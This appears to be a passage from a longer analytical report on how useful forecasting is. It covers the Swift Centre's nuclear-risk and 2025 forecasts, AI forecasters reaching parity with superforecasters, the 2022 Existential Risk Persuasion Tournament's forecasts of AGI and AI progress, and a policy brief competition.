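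Three weeks after its first forecast, the panel cut its estimate to about 4%. Only about one percentage point of the fall was due to the time that had passed, so the forecasters had mostly changed their minds. One pointed out that Russia was mobilising hundreds of thousands of troops and bombing Ukraine's energy infrastructure, so it didn't look like it had run out of conventional options. The Swift Centre's *The consequences of Russia using a nuclear weapon* then gave forecasts for 14 possible consequences, which the Centre had chosen and refined from the panel's suggestions.

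For most of these questions, the panel gave one probability if there was a detonation and another if there wasn't. It put the chance of a NATO country's forces entering Ukraine to fight within 90 days at 58% with a detonation and 0.6% without. For Putin leaving office, the figures were 44% and 4.2%. This format is more useful for planning than 4% alone, but the averages can hide disagreement. One forecaster put the chance of NATO forces entering Ukraine at 90% and another at 1%, so the 58% average may not have matched anyone's view.

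The forecasts did reach some readers with a decision to make. Samotsvety (2022), another forecasting group, had published its own estimates and said it would recommend leaving if Russia used a tactical nuclear weapon in Ukraine. On 19 October it added that these estimates seemed out of date and directed readers to the Swift Centre's.

Nobody used a nuclear weapon, and none of the turning points in the table happened before April 2023. The 71% forecast for Sievierodonetsk therefore scores 0.50 on the scale from 0 to 1, twice as bad as a 50% forecast would have scored. The conditional forecasts, which Story considers the most useful, can't be scored because their conditions never came true, so they have the least evidence of accuracy.

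### The Centre's record in 2025

Newport (2026), the Swift Centre's executive director, says the Centre correctly forecast that India and Pakistan would not fight a significant war in 2025, that H5N1 bird flu would not become a devastating pandemic and that the oil market would withstand the conflict between Israel and Iran. He also says it identified the rising risk of US engagement in Venezuela weeks before the mainstream press did. The Venezuela warning is the most impressive, because it is the kind Story wants forecasters to give. In the other cases the panel was right that something dramatic wouldn't happen. That can be valuable to an anxious client, but base rates would usually lead to the same forecast.

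The Centre's Brier score for the year was 0.115 on 13 questions. If the scale runs from 0 to 1, that is far better than the 0.25 for always saying 50%, but it may not be better than saying 10% to every question without doing any research. That strategy would score about 0.07 if one of the events happened and about 0.13 if two did, so a single event could determine whether the Centre did better.

The difficulty of the questions matters just as much. Entropic Thoughts' *ACX 2025 Prediction Contest Retrospective* lists one forecaster's results across several public contests. He placed 31st out of 842 in one with a score of 0.17, and 17th out of 378 in another with a much worse score of 0.23. Both ranks are in the top 5%, so the second contest's questions were probably much harder.

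Small samples also make it hard to tell good forecasters apart. *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents* (Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) introduces a test of 1,417 questions about past events, which AI systems answer from a fixed archive of documents. The test can detect differences in accuracy as small as 0.004. Precision improves with the square root of the number of questions, so a test of 13 similar questions could only detect differences of about 0.04 or more. The Centre's score would be more informative if compared with the score of another panel or a market on the same 13 questions.

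### The dispute over funding

In 2026 effective altruists, who try to direct money where it does the most good, argued over whether to keep funding forecasting. Critics said that donors in the movement had spent close to $100 million, mostly on platforms, tools and research, and that this had improved few decisions. They thought forecasting had survived because it was part of the movement's culture and fun to do. Story had said much the same in 2022, but the critics also concluded that donors should stop funding it.

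The Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock co-founded, replied that it had informed AI companies' safety policies and advised senior US national security officials, but couldn't publish most of the details. It gave one public example of the kind Story had struggled to find. Its forecasters had predicted that AI systems would soon max out most existing benchmarks, which helped prompt the funder Coefficient Giving to invite proposals for better ones. The institute also admitted that its influence was still far less than it had hoped.

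The Swift Centre agreed with part of the criticism. It said that forecasting had probably received too much money and that most of it had gone to the wrong things, while almost nobody had funded work with the people who make decisions. It denied having received millions itself and said that most of its income came from organisations paying for projects. That meets the test Story set in 2023, when he said forecasters must produce information that people value more than it costs. Payments from clients are better evidence than a good Brier score that they find the work useful, but clients also pay for advice that merely reassures them. Without more public cases, donors have to rely largely on what both organisations say about their own work.

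### Which objections survive AI forecasters

AI systems now match top human forecasters on standard questions for a few dollars a question. In July 2025, *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* compared AI models with people on 464 questions from Metaculus. The best models beat the site's crowd but clearly trailed a group of expert forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* later put the best model 2.7 percentage points behind superforecasters on a rescaled Brier score, and reported that models had gained 2.4 points in the year to October 2025. In July 2026 the institute reported that AI had reached parity.

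Story's objections about cost and participation no longer apply to questions that an AI system can answer from available documents. A hundred forecasts cost hundreds of dollars instead of a six-figure sum, and the system will answer a dull question about next quarter's sales as readily as one about an election. The case for using tournaments to find human talent is also weaker. But an employee contest can still reveal information that nobody has written down. The Siemens traders may have known from their own work that the project was late, which an AI system could not have learned from the official plan.

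Forecasts that take little effort to produce also ease the problem of narrow questions. Instead of asking one question about a missile, an analyst can ask fifty about North Korea, covering its arms sales, troop movements, food supply and several kinds of missile test. Somebody still has to decide which of the fifty answers would change a plan. AI systems can suggest questions, but tests that supply the questions can't show whether a system would have thought of the important one. Parity on those tests therefore does little to answer Story's complaint that the question often comes too late.

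Story's complaint that contests mostly produce data about the forecasters now also applies to tests of AI forecasters. Liptay and colleagues say existing benchmarks rank forecasters by accuracy but give little insight into why some do better. Their own test records each system's full reasoning, which is closer to the written comments Story asks his panel for.

The biggest remaining doubt is about conditional questions. An AI system can produce thousands of them, but researchers can score only those whose conditions come true, and parity on ordinary questions doesn't guarantee parity on these. Researchers can partially check the forecasts by testing whether they are consistent. Suppose a system gives a new tax a 20% chance of passing, and says a company has a 50% chance of moving abroad if it passes and a 10% chance if it doesn't. The overall chance of a move must then be 0.2 × 50% + 0.8 ×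 10%, or 18%. If the system gives 30% when asked directly, at least one of its answers is wrong. But consistent answers can also be wrong, and the system can still confuse what a tax would cause with what tends to happen in countries that pass one. A government can learn more by recording conditional forecasts before it chooses a policy, then scoring the ones for the policy it chooses.

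## Long-range forecasts about transformative AI

Forecasts about transformative AI, meaning AI whose effect on society would be comparable to that of the industrial revolution, often run to 2070 or 2100, whereas a government can score a forecast about a new tax within a few years. In his essay, his answers to Quillette and the published text of his conversation with de Neufville, Story gives no view on when such AI will arrive or how dangerous it will be. But AI experts and other superforecasters have made forecasts on the subject, which makes it possible to see how well the methods he recommends work for it.

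### What changes over decades

The Good Judgment Project's questions closed within months, so volunteers soon learned whether they were overconfident, and the researchers could identify the best forecasters. A forecast for 2070 offers neither benefit, because most of the people making it will have retired before anyone can score it.

Even then, the score would be limited evidence of who is the better forecaster. Suppose Greta gives transformative AI a 4% chance of arriving by 2070 and Hugo gives it 16%. If it hasn't arrived by then, Greta gave the actual outcome a 96% chance and Hugo gave it 84%, so someone who had trusted them equally should now favour Greta by only 53% to 47%. If it has arrived, the same person should favour Hugo by 80% to 20%, which is more informative but still rests on one event.

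Base rates are also harder to find, because the industrial revolution happened only once. A forecaster could compare AI with electricity, with past predictions of human-level machines that failed, or with the recent trend in AI test scores, and each gives a different starting point. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) reports that superforecasters and experts argued over this in 2022. Some pointed to the speed of recent progress, and others replied that this gave the last few years too much weight. They also disagreed about whether AI systems would keep improving as developers used more computing power or would need new breakthroughs.

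Hadshar adds that there is little evidence that superforecasters' skill extends to technical subjects, distant dates or unprecedented events. Forecasting transformative AI involves all three. Tetlock's study of pundits doesn't show how quickly a superforecaster's advantage fades, because the pundits weren't selected for the accuracy of their past forecasts.

### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute tested superforecasters and experts in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022 and covered threats to humanity's survival. The organisers wanted to know whether people with opposing views could persuade each other, and whether people who were accurate on short-range questions tended to hold particular views on long-range ones. Hadshar counts 80 superforecasters and 89 experts among the 169 participants, but the Forecasting Research Institute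 (2025) reports 89 superforecasters and 80 experts.

The tournament had four stages, and participants began by forecasting alone. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes how the organisers then put superforecasters and experts into separate online groups. Later they merged each superforecaster group with an expert group, and everyone debated again and resubmitted their forecasts.

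The institute offered prizes for good explanations and for accuracy on questions that would resolve in 2024 and 2030. For more distant questions it used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what other forecasters will say. This gives them a reason to think carefully, and they can be scored without waiting until 2100. But the method can't correct a mistake that all the forecasters share, because the best score then goes to whoever predicts the mistake.

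In the months after the tournament, the institute surveyed participants again, this time without prizes or discussion. These are the median answers:

| Event | Superforecasters | All experts | AI experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial general intelligence by 2070 | 13% | 25% | 20% |
| Transformative AI by 2070 | 3.8% | 16% | 15% |
| A year of more than 15% world growth by 2100 | 3% | 10% | 5% |

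Artificial general intelligence (AGI) here meant cheap AI systems that could fully replace human labour, or that changed the world as deeply as such systems would. The survey defined transformative AI by growth alone, requiring a year in which world output was more than 15% above its previous peak. World output usually grows by about 3% a year, but at 15% it would double in five years. An AI system that transformed warfare without speeding up growth would not meet this definition, nor would one that killed everyone before growth sped up. A forecaster could be very worried about AI and still give a low probability of transformative AI.

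The figures for transformative AI and for growth can't both be right. Any year of such growth before 2070 is also before 2100, so the chance by 2100 must be at least as high, but all three groups gave a lower one. This is the conjunction fallacy, and political scientists made the same mistake about Poland. Taking medians doesn't explain the inconsistency, because the medians would have been consistent if every respondent had been. The superforecasters' inconsistency was small, but the AI experts gave 15% for the earlier date and 5% for the later one.

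The wording of a question could matter as much as who answered it. During the tournament, superforecasters gave a 20.5% chance that Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on AI risk, would say by 2050 that AGI existed. In the survey, they gave only a 13% chance that AGI itself would exist by 2070. These answers don't strictly conflict, because Bostrom might use a looser definition, but a reader who saw only one would get a very different impression depending on which it was.

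Hadshar also reports a forecast made by putting some of the superforecasters' answers into a model by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, which estimates when the computing power needed to train transformative AI will be attainable. This gives a probability of about 35% by 2070, roughly nine times the superforecasters' direct answer. The model relies on Cotra's assumptions about how much computing power is necessary and uses a broader definition of transformative AI, so 35% isn't the superforecasters' own view. The difference shows that breaking a long-range question into parts, which forecasters often recommend, can produce a very different number from asking it directly.

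Four months of discussion hardly narrowed the gap between the two groups. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, find this puzzling if participants were weighing evidence as ideal reasoners would. They think it more likely that people looked for evidence that confirmed their views, especially when they ran little risk of being embarrassed by a wrong forecast. They note that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. That fits their explanation, but it also fits a sincere belief that the danger is far off.

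Discussion brought the superforecasters closer together. One question asked when a single AI system would pass four tests, including a two-hour conversation with judges trying to expose it as a machine. The superforecasters' median was 2060, and the spread of their estimates shrank by 38% during the tournament. The AI experts' median was 2046, and their spread grew by 35%, although only nine of them answered. Researchers will have to wait to check whether the group that moved closer together also became more accurate, which they could do sooner in a short-range tournament.

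### Scoring the short-range questions

The proposal *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* had called for tournaments that "preserve rigorous accountability for short-term accuracy" while also asking about distant threats. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* calls the AI result particularly surprising.

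One question asked when an AI system would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school pupils. AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and experts in the field 8.6%. On the Brier scale from 0 to 1, their scores are:

Superforecasters: (0.023 − 1)² = 0.95

Experts: (0.086 − 1)² = 0.84

Both scores are very poor, but a single outcome can't show that either group was badly calibrated. Events with a 2.3% chance happen about once in 43 times, so someone who answers 172 questions should expect a few such surprises. The result counts in the experts' favour because they had thought it 3.7 times as likely as the superforecasters had.

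It also wasn't the only surprise. AI systems did much better than participants expected on three other tests:

| What AI systems achieved | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (academic knowledge) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

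If these four results were independent, the chance of all of them happening would be about 1 in 32,000 by the superforecasters' figures and 1 in 500 by the experts'. That would be strong evidence for the experts, favouring them by a factor of about 65. But the same improvements in language models drove all four results, so together they may be little more evidence than a single result, which favours the experts by a factor of between two and four. The superforecasters clearly underestimated AI progress, but we can't tell from four related questions how much they would underestimate it in general.

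In an earlier contest, however, forecasters did better than experts. In 2021 the machine-learning professor Jacob Steinhardt asked forecasters how high the best MMLU score, then 44%, would be in about a year. They predicted 57.1%, but it reached 67.5%. Experts underestimated progress even more, according to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025).

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate across the 2022 tournament as a whole. This is partly because the experts expected faster change in both AI and climate technology, which helped them on AI but hurt them on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, when superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. The experts had also expected nearly twice as much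 carbon capture from the air as the superforecasters had, and both forecasts were far too high.

Individuals in both groups failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. These rules were harder to beat than they sound, because many questions concerned unlikely events or things that change slowly. Taking the median forecast improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, a large gain that supports Story's advice to combine forecasts, but the median still didn't beat the trend rule.

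The institute had hoped to use short-range accuracy to judge whose long-range views to believe, but it found almost no correlation between participants' accuracy and their estimates of the risks by 2100. The scores may be too noisy to reveal a real link, because they were based on only 38 questions, many about events that nearly everyone thought unlikely. But for now, Story's advice to prefer people with good records doesn't favour either side of the argument about AI risk.

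### Sceptics and concerned experts

In a later study, the Forecasting Research Institute had 22 people who disagreed about AI risk spend eight weeks working on their disagreement. The "concerned" participants, all experts in relevant fields, gave a 20% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The sceptics, mainly superforecasters, gave 0.12%. The organisers had chosen people because they disagreed, so neither figure represents forecasters in general.

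The two sides looked for cruxes, meaning questions that would resolve by 2030 and change their minds the most. This was a sensible way to bring some feedback into a debate about 2100, but views hardly converged. The reason may be that a forecaster's current estimate has to equal the average of the estimates they might hold later, weighted by how likely each one is. Suppose a sceptic would raise their estimate from 0.12% to 5% if AI systems showed some alarming ability by 2030, but thinks there is only a 1% chance of that. If the ability doesn't appear, their estimate falls only to about 0.07%. The sceptic doesn't expect to see the evidence that would change their mind, so agreeing on the crux barely narrows the disagreement today.

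Combining the two forecasts doesn't solve the problem either. The plain average of 20% and 0.12% is about 10%. Another way to average them, taking the square root of the product of their odds, gives about 1.7%. For short-range questions, statisticians can test which formula does better on past results, but there are no past results for human extinction. A government that wanted one number would have to choose between 10% and 1.7% on other grounds.

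### How forecasts have moved since

Experts have sharply brought forward their forecasts for advanced AI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites a large survey of experts with a median date of 2047 for "high-level machine intelligence", 13 years earlier than in a survey a year before. Their date for the full automation of labour moved from 2164 to 2116. The two questions describe similar abilities, yet the dates are 69 years apart. The review attributes the gap partly to the time businesses need to adopt a technology, but a gap that long is hard to explain by adoption time alone.

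A 13-year shift in one year can be a fair response to new evidence, such as OpenAI's release of ChatGPT between the two surveys. Repeated shifts in the same direction are more worrying, because a forecaster who expects to choose an earlier date next year should choose it now. A long series of such revisions suggests that people are updating too slowly.

To follow these changes, the Forecasting Research Institute launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel in November 2025. Its 339 experts from computer science, the AI industry, economics and policy make forecasts roughly once a month. Following the same people makes it easier to tell whether a shift in the forecasts comes from people changing their minds or from different people answering. Frequent short-range questions also give forecasters some of the feedback that forecasts for 2070 lack.

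AI progress has continued to exceed the 2022 forecasts. Little more than a year after the Olympiad result, AI systems were proving theorems that mathematicians had tried to prove for decades. Anyone who gave the gold medal a 2.3% chance now has good reason to expect faster progress in AI. It is less clear how much they should raise the probability they gave to 15% growth, because growth also depends on how quickly people can build factories, change laws and reorganise work. The tournament's next large set of questions resolves in 2030, including whether Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and AI experts 9%.

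### The Swift Centre's policy competition

The Swift Centre instead asks about AI over the next two years and tries to get its forecasts to people in government. In February 2026 it launched a competition in which participants turned its forecasts into advice for a minister. Newport, the centre's executive director, ran the competition, so it isn't evidence of Story's views on AI.

The Swift Centre chose five topics with a horizon of 18 to 24 months: how autonomously AI systems could act, jobs in British finance and IT, a possible crash in AI investment, weapons that fire without human approval, and biological threats that involve language models. Participants received a forecast on each, with the panel's reasons. They picked one topic, set out up to three policy options with costs and risks, and recommended one in the format British officials use.

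They produced 29 briefs, which the Centre put on a public dashboard with the five forecasts. Judges with experience in fields such as energy, defence and AI policy graded the briefs. In the Swift Centre's *Bridging the Gap on AI Safety Policy*, Newport highlights briefs on topics including India's exposure to a crash in the AI chip market and British military doctrine for autonomous weapons.

Newport argues that most work on AI policy only draws attention to a problem, and that outsiders can have more effect by writing the options and recommendations that officials would otherwise have to draft. He describes policy as two predictions: what is likely to happen, and how an intervention would change it. The Centre's forecasters supplied the first prediction, but the participants had to supply the second. If the panel gives an outbreak a 10% chance and a brief says that a new screening rule would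 halve it, the case for the rule depends on the second estimate, which may come from someone with no forecasting record. Asking the panel for conditional forecasts on the best options would provide that estimate from forecasters.

The Swift Centre says it will help the people who wrote the highest-rated briefs reach decision-makers, but it reports no decision that any brief changed. The competition therefore doesn't yet provide the example that Story struggled to find in 2022. The forecasts should come due by early 2028, so the Centre will at least be able to score them.
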